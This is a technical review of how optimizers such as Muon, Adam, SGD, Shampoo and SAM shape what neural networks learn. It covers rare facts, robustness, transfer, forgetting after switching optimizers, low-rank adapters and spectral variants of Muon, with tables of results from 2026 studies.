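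Small transformers showed a similar difference. One model learned from 90% children's stories and 10% arithmetic sequences, in which it had to infer from two examples what number to add to a third. With Muon, accuracy on the stories and the arithmetic rose at more similar rates than with SGD, and the model did better on the arithmetic. Adam performed about as well as Muon.

If we know which examples belong to the rare groups, a more direct remedy is to give their errors more weight in the loss. On coloured digits, this reweighting made normalised SGD learn common and rare groups at the same rate, and very early in training it did better than Muon with the ordinary loss. Combining Muon with reweighting worked better still. Muon alone had a weaker effect than reweighting, but it doesn't require group labels.

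### Rare facts in language models

Language models must learn many facts that appear only a few times in their training text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* that much of Muon's advantage over Adam comes from learning these rare facts better. They treat some of a transformer's matrices as associative memories. Such a matrix turns a vector for "the capital of France" into a vector for "Paris", and it can store many such pairs.

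Suppose both vectors for the French fact are (1, 0), and the vectors for "the capital of Italy" and "Rome" are both (0, 1). If the French fact appears 100 times as often as the Italian one, the gradient matrix has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, up to sign and scale. GD then moves 100 times as far towards the French fact as towards the Italian one, while Muon moves equally far towards both.

Sign descent also treats the two facts equally here, because each fact has its own entry in the matrix, but it can behave very differently if the facts share entries. Suppose we replace the two vectors with (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length 1, and the first fact is three times as common as the second. The gradient then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), up to scale, which is the matrix used earlier to compare the update rules. All its entries are positive, so sign descent at first learns only the common fact.

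With many facts, the differences can be extreme. Suppose there are 10,000 facts, with vectors at right angles to each other, and 2,000 common facts make up 80% of the data. Each common fact is 16 times as frequent as a rare one. One GD step large enough to give the right answer a probability of 90% on common facts gives it only about 0.02% on rare facts, compared with 0.01% for guessing. One step of Spectral GD that reaches 90% on the common facts also reaches almost 90% on the rare ones. Wang and colleagues proved general versions of both results and extended the second to many steps. They also showed that sign descent can produce either outcome, depending on the vectors.

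They then trained a language model with 160 million weights on questions about more than 200,000 fictional people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. SGD, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the most common people. SGD did poorly on the rare ones, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than Adam, with less variation between runs. When the researchers made the frequencies more even, the gap between Muon and Adam narrowed, as the gap between optimizers had on CIFAR-10.

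To find out where the advantage comes from, Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text this time, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.924 |
| Attention: queries and keys | 3.893 |
| Attention: values and outputs | 3.764 |
| Values, outputs and feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
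| All | 3.565 |

The query and key matrices determine which earlier words a model attends to. The other matrices carry the retrieved information and, according to earlier research, store facts. Using Muon only for these matrices gave 94% of the total improvement. A model with 700 million weights showed the same pattern. On a task that depends mainly on queries and keys, Muon did no better than Adam on the rare cases.

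The total gap of 0.36 is surprisingly large. lucaslingle found almost no difference between tuned AdamW and Muon in a larger model, so poor settings for Adam may account for part of the gap. This matters more for estimating how much Muon helps in general than for comparing matrices to see where it helps in this set-up.

Learning rare facts is also a different goal from finding a shared rule. In the routing task, the rule had the strongest gradients, and Spectral GD missed it. A rare fact usually doesn't follow from a rule, so the model has to store it separately, and an optimizer that gives weak directions more weight is well suited to that. But errors in the training data can look like rare facts, so an optimizer that learns rare facts quickly might learn those errors just as quickly. The experiments on fictional people don't test this.

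### A rule based on strength

The evidence suggests that learning the strongest feature first, as SGD does, helps when that feature is the wanted one, while an optimizer that learns features more evenly, such as Muon, helps when the wanted feature is weak. This applies when the data allow several solutions, or when training stops before the model has fully learned the weak features.

We must be able to measure a feature's strength without knowing which optimizer performed better, or the rule would be circular. The best experiments meet this requirement. Vasudeva and colleagues measured the variation due to colour in the coloured digits and set the class sizes in CIFAR, while Dragutinović and colleagues controlled the brightness of the pixel. In Waterbirds and CelebA, it is much less clear which feature is stronger, especially for a network already trained on other photographs, and SGD and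 Adam performed about equally well there.

The rule is also less reliable for Adam than for Muon, because Adam's effect depends on how a feature is spread across individual weights. Adam often matched Muon on rare classes and spurious features but did worse on rare facts.

To apply the rule, one has to know which feature is wanted. If both features fit the training data, the training loss can't show this, but a small set of examples in which the features disagree can. The comparisons on Dominoes, MultiNLI and CelebA used such examples to choose each optimizer's settings, and one could also use them to choose the optimizer.

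## Does the pretraining optimizer affect what a model does later?

Developers usually pretrain a model on a large, general dataset to give it broad abilities, then fine-tune it on far less data for a narrower task. If optimizers lead to different solutions, the choice of pretraining optimizer could affect how well the model handles damaged inputs, how easily it learns new tasks and how much it forgets while learning them. Controlled experiments from 2026 found that Muon and Adam differed in all three respects. The researchers pretrained models with 11 to 561 million weights and fine-tuned existing models with up to 13 billion.

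### Damaged inputs and new tasks

Ruan and colleagues pretrained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer (ViT-S). They also pretrained two GPT-2-style language models on web text. They used the same data and the same amount of training for every optimizer, and tuned the learning rate for each one. They left SGD out of the language experiments because it trains such models poorly.

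They then tested the models on artificially damaged inputs. The images had 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and bad weather, at five strengths each. The text had typing errors, with letters inserted, dropped, swapped or replaced by a neighbouring letter on the keyboard.

| Model | Measure | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | accuracy, corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
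| ViT-S | accuracy, corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | perplexity, misspelled text | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| GPT-2, 354 million weights | perplexity, misspelled text | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

Muon did best on average in all four models (lower perplexity is better), but it barely beat SGD on the convolutional network, ResNet-18. SGD was slightly ahead there on blurred images (27.2% to 27.1%) and digital corruptions (37.8% to 37.6%), though both gaps are within the variation between runs. SGD and Muon both beat Adam more clearly on that network. These tests provide little evidence about spurious features, because a blurred photograph of a bird still has its usual background.

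To test transfer to new tasks, Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained only a new linear classifier on top of each. The tasks were to recognise satellite images, flowers, dishes and car models. Muon had the highest average accuracy in all eight combinations of network and task, often by a small margin. On car models, ResNet-18 reached 53.0% with Muon, 52.5% with SGD and 49.2% with Adam. The corresponding figures for ViT-S were 46.4%, 40.4% and 44.8%.

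All the weights of the language models were fine-tuned with Adam on three sets of instructions with example answers. On all three, the models pretrained with Muon ended with lower perplexity than those pretrained with Adam. On the Alpaca set, the smaller model reached a perplexity of 15.1 after Muon pretraining and 16.3 after Adam pretraining. The larger model reached 12.2 after Muon and 12.5 after Adam, with only one run per optimizer.

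Ruan and colleagues link the robustness to margins and the transfer to effective rank. In the final layer of ViT-S, the average margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes) was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with Adam and 2.74 with SGD. Accuracy on corrupted images follows the same order. But the margin isn't divided by any norm of the weights, so it also grows when a model merely becomes more confident.

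They measured the effective rank of the hidden states, which are a layer's outputs for many different inputs, using squared singular values. Averaged over layers, the effective rank in ViT-S was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. In the smaller GPT-2 it was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam, and in the larger one 29.7 and 28.3. A higher effective rank doesn't reliably mean better transfer, though. The ViT-S trained with SGD had a higher effective rank than the one trained with Adam but did clearly worse on dishes and car models.

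### Better features or just a lower loss?

Comparing models trained on equal budgets can't show whether Muon learns better features. A faster optimizer reaches a lower loss within the same budget, and a model that predicts ordinary text better will normally predict misspelled text better too.

In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pretrained a version of GPT-2 with about 123 million weights on 8 billion tokens of web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon. Muon's loss on held-out web text was 0.036 lower. The gap that Ruan and colleagues found on misspelled text, 39.7 against 37.9, corresponds to a loss difference of 0.047. If Ruan's models differed on clean text by as much as Liu's did, roughly three quarters of Muon's apparent robustness would come from its being a better language model in general.

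Liu and colleagues also report results that are harder to explain in this way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the loss on three kinds of text that differ from the pretraining data.

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, as in pretraining | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions and answers (Alpaca) | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Math problems (MetaMathQA) | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
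| Programming (Magicoder) | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

Muon's advantage was about seven to nine times as large on the unfamiliar text as on the pretraining text, as one would expect if training with Muon produced features that carry over better to new text. But both optimizers used a learning rate of 0.003, which may not have suited them equally well.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gives clearer evidence that a pretraining method can improve a model's later behaviour without lowering its pretraining loss. SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which favours flat minima. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compared it with AdamW on language models with 60 million weights, trained on 192 billion tokens. The SAM models had a similar or worse pretraining loss, but when both kinds of model were fine-tuned to the same performance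 on a new task, the SAM models forgot less of what they had learned before.

For Muon, the only comparison at equal loss is theoretical. Ruan and colleagues analysed a one-layer classifier whose classes fall into groups, such as breeds of dog. The input for each class contains a feature shared by the whole group and one unique to the class. The shared features add to the differences between groups, so these differences form the stronger directions in the data.

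Suppose there are three groups of three classes, and every feature has strength 1. The formulas then give these results when the training loss reaches 0.5.

| | Score gap within a group | Score gap between groups | Effective rank of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral GD (simplified Muon) | 2.05 | 2.73 | 6.3 |
| GD | 1.77 | 2.96 | 4.6 |
| Sign descent (simplified Adam) | 1.60 | 3.20 | 3.7 |

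At the same loss, Spectral GD is better at telling one breed of dog from another, while sign descent is better at telling dogs from cars. Ruan and colleagues proved that, with many groups and classes, the smallest gap is widest under Spectral GD, which also has the highest effective rank, although the comparison with GD doesn't cover extremely low losses. This supports the idea that Muon's features suit tasks that depend on fine distinctions. By the same formulas, sign descent would do better on a later task that only required telling the groups apart.

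### Changing optimizers before fine-tuning

A model often gets worse at its earlier tasks when it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured forgetting by the loss on web text after fine-tuning, and learning by the loss on the new task. Since a lower learning rate tends to reduce both learning and forgetting, they tried several learning rates and compared the best combinations of the two losses that each optimizer could reach.

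On all three new tasks, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, for both the AdamW-pretrained and the Muon-pretrained model. SGD also learned the tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting. On the AdamW-pretrained Llama 2-7B, fine-tuning on math also gave a better trade-off with AdamW than with Muon. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that Muon often remains competitive with AdamW for fine-tuning AdamW-pretrained language models, although changing optimizers can erode what a model has learned.

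Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained two models with 561 million weights each on about 11 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. They searched for the best learning rate in every case and averaged three runs. The table gives the final perplexities.

| | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Muon | 14.38 | 14.84 |
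| Pretrained with Adam | 15.13 | 14.95 |

Switching optimizers after pretraining raised perplexity by 0.46 for the Muon-pretrained model and by 0.18 for the Adam-pretrained one. It also lowered the best learning rate, which for Adam was 0.03 on the Adam-pretrained model and 0.009 on the Muon-pretrained one. Qu and colleagues conclude that a model tolerates large updates less well when they come from an optimizer other than the one used in pretraining.

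These results are compatible with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose Muon-pretrained language models did better even when fine-tuned with Adam. Ruan and colleagues compared different starting models under the same fine-tuning optimizer, while Qu and colleagues mainly compared fine-tuning optimizers on the same starting model. In the table, the Muon-pretrained model reached 14.84 after switching to Adam, slightly better than the 14.95 of the model that used Adam throughout. It had started with a lower perplexity, about 20.1 compared with 21.1, and the switch did not erase this lead. Fine-tuning with Adam therefore probably reduced Muon's advantage in Ruan and colleagues' experiments.

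### Why a change might cause forgetting

Muon and Adam produce measurably different weights. Liu and colleagues compared stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. Singular values of 3 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.1, and two equal values give 2. The stable rank averaged 114.7 with Muon and 65.8 with AdamW across the layers of their GPT-2 models. Qu and colleagues also found higher stable ranks with Muon in the attention matrices of their larger models.

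Qu and colleagues attribute the harm from changing optimizers to implicit bias. Adam and Muon tend toward solutions that are small in different norms, so switching optimizers after pretraining may change the weights in ways that don't fit their existing structure. They illustrate this with a linear layer trained to map one input x to one output y. Starting from zero, sign descent and Spectral GD reach different exact solutions, each the smallest in the norm associated with its optimizer.

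The illustration shows that the two biases differ, but it doesn't explain the experiments. Both solutions have rank 1, so they can't account for the difference in stable rank. In the same model, the relative damage that the two optimizers do to an old task depends only on the old and new inputs, so the same optimizer would do less damage however the weights had been pretrained. In the experiments, the better choice reversed with the pretraining optimizer. Qu and colleagues say that there is still no theoretical explanation.

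Liu and colleagues propose that the pretraining optimizer affects later forgetting through activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. If fine-tuning changes a layer's weights by Δ, the layer's output for an old activation x changes by Δx, and forgetting is roughly proportional to the average squared size of this change. The same weight update can therefore cause more or less forgetting depending on the old activations.

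AdamW produced sparser activations than Muon, with more of their total size in a few entries. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the norms behind the two optimizers. A layer's output can't exceed its largest weight times the sum of the absolute values of its inputs. Adam limits the largest weight, which in effect penalizes that sum, and such penalties are known to produce sparse results. Muon instead relates the lengths of the input and output, which doesn't favor sparsity. They also built two optimizers from other norms, and the activations were sparse where this explanation implies they should be.

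A layer with four inputs and one output shows how sparsity could affect forgetting. Suppose the new task's gradient is (3, 1, 1, 1), up to sign. Sign descent changes all four weights by the same amount, while Spectral GD changes them in proportion to the gradient, because a matrix with one row has only one nonzero singular value. We can scale the two updates so that, to first order, they improve the new task equally.

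| Old input | Change in old output, sign descent | Change in old output, Spectral GD |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse: (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Spread out: (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Sign descent disturbs the sparse input less than Spectral GD does, while Spectral GD disturbs the spread-out input less. If Adam produces sparse activations and Muon produces spread-out ones, then each optimizer does less damage than the other to a model it pretrained.

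However, the result depends on which input is active. For the sparse input (0, 1, 0, 0), Spectral GD would change the output by only 0.08. Liu and colleagues' theorem excludes such cases by assuming that updates affect old inputs about as strongly as their norms allow. The measured activations make this mechanism plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the activations separately to test whether forgetting changed with them.

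### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a model without changing its pretrained weights. It freezes each pretrained matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

W = W₀ + cBA,

where c is a fixed number and only B and A change during training. The rank r of the adapter is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 8 has about 25,000 weights, compared with 2.4 million in the original.

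Qu and colleagues expected adapters to help because they limit how far fine-tuning can alter a model. In their experiment on Wikipedia text, rank-8 adapters reduced the penalty for changing optimizers from 0.46 to 0.28 after Muon pretraining and from 0.18 to 0.05 after Adam pretraining. The team then fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on three kinds of task.

| Task | All weights, Adam | All weights, Muon | Adapters, Adam | Adapters, Muon |
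|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 61.7% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Code | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.9% | 29.5% |
| Commonsense questions | 67.5% | 67.6% | 67.4% | 67.4% |

Adapters removed Muon's disadvantage, but partly by lowering Adam's scores. On math, Muon gained about two points and Adam lost two. On code, both did much worse with adapters. Fine-tuning all the weights with Adam still gave the best average.

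Two further measurements support the idea that large changes to the weights are the problem. In full fine-tuning on math, Muon changed the direction of the weights 5.6 times as much as Adam did, measured by cosine distance from the pretrained weights. With adapters, the ratio was only 0.7. The problem also returned at high adapter ranks, where Muon's accuracy on math fell while Adam's kept improving. An orthogonalized update to a full matrix can move thousands of directions by equal amounts, but a rank-8 adapter can change the matrix in only eight.

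Whether adapters reduce forgetting depends on how researchers choose the learning rate. Qu and colleagues tested the math models on commonsense questions that Llama 2-7B had answered with 63.5% accuracy before fine-tuning. Accuracy fell to 56.8% with Adam and 55.4% with Muon when fine-tuning changed all the weights, and to 57.7% with Adam and 56.9% with Muon when it used adapters. By contrast, for every adapter run, Liu and colleagues could find a run that changed all the weights, learned at least as much and forgot less.

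The results differ because Qu and colleagues used the learning rate that was best for the new task, while Liu and colleagues also considered lower rates. At those lower rates, ordinary fine-tuning learned slightly less but forgot much less. When Liu and colleagues kept only the best rate for the new task, they also found that adapters learned less and forgot less than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does Muon memorise too readily?

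If it's best to keep the same optimizer, a fair comparison of Muon and AdamW should use each one in both stages. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-2. Muon gave a clearly better trade-off between learning and forgetting on instructions and a slightly better one on code, but a slightly worse one on math. It had started with a large advantage on all three, so it lost most of its lead on code and all of it on math. They interpret this as a weakness in learning to reason, though here they measured the loss on math text, not the number of problems solved.

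They suspect that Muon starts memorising individual examples before it has fully learned the patterns they share, which would do most harm when data are scarce. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models on 40 million tokens of web text after shuffling the tokens in about half of the passages. Shuffling destroys the grammar and meaning, so a model can learn these passages only by memorising them. They then gave each model 128 tokens from a training passage and checked whether it continued the passage exactly.

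| | Ordinary text, next token | Ordinary text, next 8 tokens | Shuffled text, next token | Shuffled text, next 8 tokens | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 93.4% | 60.3% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 2.31 |
| AdamW | 90.1% | 49.8% | 55.8% | 7.0% | 1.44 |
| Muon | 88.9% | 44.8% | 65.0% | 12.2% | 1.14 |

All three optimizers learned the ordinary text first, but Muon began to memorise the shuffled text much earlier than the others. This fits the theory of strong and weak directions, since the order of tokens in a single shuffled passage is a very weak pattern. The tendency that helps Muon learn rare facts also seems to make it memorise noise faster.

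The training losses are far apart, so we can't tell how much the models would have memorised at equal loss. Still, a lower loss normally goes with better accuracy on ordinary text, but Muon had the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy there. A more serious limitation is that the ordinary passages also came from the training set, so a model could continue them correctly either by memorising them or by understanding the language. Telling these apart would require text the model had never seen. The models were also trained from scratch, so the link to Muon's fine-tuning results is still a conjecture.

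Ruan's finding that Muon learns more transferable features is compatible with this. That study used Muon only to pretrain its language models, where text is plentiful, and used Adam to fine-tune them on small instruction datasets. A tendency to store detail could help during pretraining and hurt during fine-tuning.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

None of the three main studies pretrained a model with more than 561 million weights. The Llama 2 results involve larger models, but all were pretrained with Adam, so the results can't show whether a large Muon-pretrained model would also do better when fine-tuned with Muon. Liu and colleagues didn't test a Muon-pretrained model with 7 billion weights because they lacked a suitable open one. At 13 billion weights, Qu and colleagues tested only adapters on code, where Muon scored 34.8% and Adam 33.2%, a difference smaller than the variation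 between runs.

Some evidence comes from larger models. According to Qu and colleagues, the developers of Moonlight, a Muon-trained model with 16 billion weights, were the first to report that changing optimizers makes fine-tuning worse. They also found that Muon spread the singular values more evenly in models larger than Qu's. Muon pretraining works for models with up to a trillion weights, such as Kimi K2. But measuring the optimizer's effect on later training would require a second model of the same design, pretrained with AdamW on the same data, and such a pair is very expensive at this scale. The effect could well differ in size for larger models, since Muon's speed advantage over tuned AdamW shrank as models grew.

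The three studies also fine-tuned only on fixed examples with known answers, not with reinforcement learning. In *Do We Need Adam?*, SGD matched AdamW in reinforcement learning, which suggests that changing optimizers need not hurt learning there. SGD also learned Liu's fine-tuning tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting, so forgetting could still differ under reinforcement learning. A direct test would take models pretrained with Muon and with AdamW, apply reinforcement learning to them with each optimizer, and measure the loss on the pretraining text before and after.

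## How can an optimizer be designed to favour a kind of solution?

Muon's high effective ranks and Adam's sparse activations are side effects of update rules built for speed. A designer can also start from a desired property, such as sparse weights or a flat minimum, and change the update to favour it. The evidence for sparse weights and low forgetting comes from theory and experiments on mostly small image networks. Researchers have tested compromises between GD and Muon on language models with around a billion weights.

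### Sparse weights

A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero, or so close to zero that deleting them barely changes the output. Powerpropagation, a method from 2021, favours such solutions by replacing every weight w with φ|φ|^(α−1), where α is greater than 1, and training φ. With α = 2, a positive weight is φ². The gradient for φ then contains φ as a factor, so weights near zero get tiny steps. Powerpropagation deliberately uses the same mechanism that creates saddle points in two-layer networks.

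Pascanu and colleagues propose changing the optimizer rather than the model. Their preconditioner, diag(|w|^b), multiplies each weight's gradient by the weight's absolute value raised to the power b. They describe the resulting dynamics as identical to Powerpropagation's, but this is exact only for infinitely small steps with b = 2 − 2/α, which gives b = 1 when α = 2.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two weights, which start at 1 and 0.01, and the correct output is 2. Both weights have the same gradient, so GD changes them by the same amount. With b = 1, the preconditioner makes the first weight's step 100 times as large as the second's. Both weights then grow by the same factor, so the second stays small.

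Adam interferes with this because it divides each gradient by its typical size. If we multiply the gradients by |w| before Adam divides them, the factor cancels and the steps are equal again. With Powerpropagation, the cancellation is only partial, because Adam takes equal steps in φ, but a step of the same size changes w less when φ is small. The table uses the sign rule with very small steps as a simplified Adam.

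| Update | Final weights | Output without the smaller weight |
|---|---|---|
| GD | 1.495 and 0.505 | 1.50 |
| GD with the preconditioner, b = 1 | 1.98 and 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Sign rule with Powerpropagation, α = 2 | 1.80 and 0.20 | 1.80 |
| Sign rule after multiplying by the weight's size | 1.495 and 0.505 | 1.50 |

All four solutions fit exactly, but only the second still fits almost as well after the deletion. Pascanu and colleagues report that Powerpropagation likewise becomes much less effective with ordinary Adam. Its inventors therefore used an optimizer that corrects for the curvature of the original loss but not the curvature their rewriting adds.

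*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) gives a more general formula. It covers a family of optimizers that runs from GD (q = 2) to sign descent (q = 1), on models that write each weight w as a product of L factors. If the factors start equal, w changes at a speed proportional to |w|^(q(L−1)/L). With two factors, a weight of 0.01 moves at a hundredth of the speed of a weight of 1 under GD, but at a tenth under sign descent. Sign descent approaches GD's two-factor behaviour only as L grows without limit. In line with this, AdamW made a ResNet-50 sparser on ImageNet only when the weights had many factors and weight decay was strong.

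The same paper also illustrates how slow movement near saddles can hurt accuracy. Fine-tuning an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave 19% accuracy with SGD at a very small learning rate, 93.6% with SGD at a tuned rate and 95.2% with Adam. On a set of flower photographs, tuned SGD reached 62% and Adam 80%. With a large vision transformer, Adam's lead over tuned SGD was less than half a percentage point on both datasets. Jacobs and colleagues attribute SGD's difficulty to saddles, and found fewer and weaker directions of downward curvature where Adam stopped than where SGD did.

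Nobody seems to have tested the preconditioner itself. Pascanu and colleagues argue for it from Powerpropagation's results, which they describe as state of the art for removing weights from trained networks. They accept that training would be slower and need careful tuning of b and the learning rate. They don't discuss that with b = 1, a weight that starts at exactly zero never moves and, with very small steps, no weight can change sign. The random initial signs would therefore matter more than usual.

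### Less forgetting

Pascanu and colleagues' other example is a network that learns several tasks in sequence. GD computes each weight's step as if the other weights were fixed. If a model adds two weights and its output is 1 too low, a learning rate of 1 raises both weights by 1, which makes the output 1 too high. A preconditioner with off-diagonal entries accounts for how moving one weight changes the other's gradient, so it can raise each weight by a half. Pascanu and colleagues suspect that GD's overshooting and correcting spreads what the network learns over more directions than necessary, leaving more for later tasks to damage.

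They tested this with Shampoo, whose preconditioners have off-diagonal entries. A network with one hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST one after another, each with the pixels rearranged differently. SGD, AdamW and Shampoo started from the same weights, with settings tuned separately for each optimizer, and training on each task stopped according to its test error. After training on all three tasks, Shampoo performed best on them, averaged over ten random seeds. With 100 hidden units, the network trained with Shampoo also had representations with the lowest effective rank.

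In a second experiment, a two-layer network was trained for one pass on images of the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair by the end. With Shampoo, it also lost accuracy on earlier pairs, but kept some. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not help.

Shampoo's low rank is surprising, because Shampoo and Muon both even out the steps across directions, and Muon's representations had a higher effective rank than Adam's in Ruan and colleagues' larger models. Small-batch noise is one possible reason for the difference, since Jacobs and Burkholz found lower ranks with smaller batches. But in their theory, noise makes Muon behave more like GD, which could explain why a gap disappears but not why Shampoo's rank falls below SGD's.

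The data may matter more. Learning the rearranged digits takes few directions, so an optimizer that avoids wasted movement could lower the rank. Web text and ImageNet contain many weak patterns, and learning them takes more directions. The difference between the optimizers could also matter, because Shampoo builds its preconditioners from all past gradients, whereas Muon orthogonalizes a single momentum matrix. Training Muon on the rearranged digits at several batch sizes would help separate these explanations.

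It's also doubtful that low rank protected the earlier tasks. In the digit-pair experiment, Adam's features for different classes pointed in more similar directions than Shampoo's. If anything, this suggests that Adam's features had lower rank, yet Adam forgot more. Keeping the features of different classes apart may be what reduces forgetting.

### Flat minima

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, is probably the best-known optimizer designed for a property other than speed. Each update has two steps. SAM first computes the gradient g and moves a short distance ρ uphill, to a nearby point where the loss is higher. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

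ε = ρg/‖g‖

w ← w − η × (gradient at w + ε)

In effect, SAM minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Suppose one minimum has zero loss and a curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.01 and a curvature of 1. With ρ = 0.05, the worst loss nearby is 0.125 for the first and about 0.011 for the second. SAM therefore favours the second minimum, even though its training loss is higher. Each SAM update takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary update because it needs two gradients, computed one after the other.

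SAM can also favour one of two settings that compute the same function. In the model that multiplies its input by p and q, p = q = 1 has a worst nearby loss of about 0.003, compared with 0.125 for p = 10 and q = 0.1. Preferring one over the other can't improve generalisation. *Beyond Magic Words* (2025), which applies flatness to the wording of prompts, lists later variants of SAM that address this problem with scale-invariant updates.

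*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports the most relevant recent result. Its SAM-pretrained language models forgot less even though their pretraining loss was no better, so a comparison of speed or pretraining loss would have missed this benefit. On generalisation, the theory for two-layer networks remains mixed, because some of the flattest solutions generalise badly.

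SAM may also affect rank. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites research by Andriushchenko and colleagues that found SAM leads to low-rank features. In contrast, Muon reached sharper minima and higher ranks than Adam on 3D shapes, yet it was more accurate. Geetika and colleagues combine sharpness-awareness with orthogonalized momentum, which lets researchers study both tendencies in one optimizer.

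### Between gradient descent and Muon

GD keeps the singular values of the gradient, while Muon replaces them all with about 1. A natural compromise is to raise each singular value to a power k between 0 and 1, which gives GD at k = 1 and Spectral GD at k = 0. If one singular value is 100 times as large as another, k = 1/2 reduces the ratio to 10 and k = 1/8 reduces it to 1.8.

We can work out what this does to the order of learning in the two-layer linear network. If a component's two weights both equal u and its target strength is s, then

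du/dt = (u(s − u²))^k.

Measuring u relative to its final value, as u = √s × v, turns this into

dv/dt = s^((3k−1)/2) × (v(1 − v²))^k.

Here v² is the share of the component already learned. At k = 1/3 the exponent of s is zero, so strong and weak components have always learned the same share of their targets. A larger k favours the strong components, and a smaller k favours the weak ones. The table again uses components with strengths 4 and 1, starting from extremely small weights.

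| Power k | A ratio of 100 becomes | Weak component learned when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (GD) | 100 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 10 | 15% |
| 1/3 | 4.6 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 3.2 | 73% |
| 1/8 | 1.8 | 100% |
| 0 (Spectral GD) | 1 | 100% |

A small departure from Muon is therefore not enough to restore the strongest-first order in this model. The threshold for L layers is 1/(2L − 1), which falls as layers are added, so a power of 1/8 would need at least five layers to favour strong components.

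The powers that researchers have mostly used are at or below the two-layer threshold. Dong and Sawin (2026), in *Muon^p*, mainly used 1/3. Computing it takes only matrix multiplications, as in Muon, but the method has to keep the original matrix. Each singular value x of the update starts at the gradient's singular value y, and the method repeatedly replaces it with

x + c(y − x³),

which stops changing when x³ = y. This is no slower than Muon. On a model with a billion weights, one optimizer step took 102 milliseconds, compared with 121 for Muon.

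They fine-tuned two versions of that model: the published Llama 3 and one they had pretrained with Muon on about 10 billion tokens. The table gives the percentage of math problems each model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model and problem set | AdamW | Muon | Muon^p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 46.4 | 41.8 | 48.3 |
| Llama 3, Numina | 40.8 | 39.7 | 42.4 |
| Muon-pretrained, GSM8K | 11.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
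| Muon-pretrained, Numina | 9.1 | 5.7 | 10.5 |

Muon came last even on the model pretrained with it, so switching optimizers can't fully explain why it does poorly in fine-tuning. This result fits the suspicion that Muon memorises too readily when data are scarce, but seems at odds with the finding that models do best when fine-tuned with their pretraining optimizer. Math may be especially hard for Muon, since it was also the only task on which Liu's Muon-trained models did worse than the AdamW-trained ones. On ordinary web text, Muon^p did no better than AdamW, with perplexities of 11.58 and 11.57, while Muon did worse at 11.70.

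In pretraining, the ranking reversed and Muon beat Muon^p with a power of 1/3. Muon still won when Dong and Sawin repeated the comparison with exact singular values, so a poor approximation was not the cause. Muon^p also produced much lower effective ranks than Muon. Dong and Sawin suggest that pretraining benefits from learning many directions, while fine-tuning needs changes in only a few.

A smaller power can help in pretraining too. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 1/8 in *HTMuon*, arguing that weak directions contain more noise and so shouldn't get full-sized steps. Compared with Muon, this reduced perplexity from 28.80 to 27.88 in a model with 60 million weights and from 22.23 to 21.25 in one with 135 million. The reduction was only 0.02 with 350 million weights and 0.16 with a billion, although for the billion-weight model they used the new update only at every fifth step to save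 time.

*Delving into Muon and Beyond* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that full flattening made training much more stable when applied to plain momentum. But on updates that Adam's rescaling had already evened out, it did no better than Adam and appeared worse than partial flattening.

### How much does the exact spectrum matter?

In *Muon is Not That Special*, Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) found that mildly negative powers worked best on a GPT-2 model. This is surprising if a power slightly above zero improves on Muon, because negative powers give the weakest directions the largest steps. They also built Kaon, an optimizer that replaces the singular values with random numbers, and its validation loss closely matched Muon's. Simply deleting the largest 5% of singular values improved on SGD but fell short of Muon.

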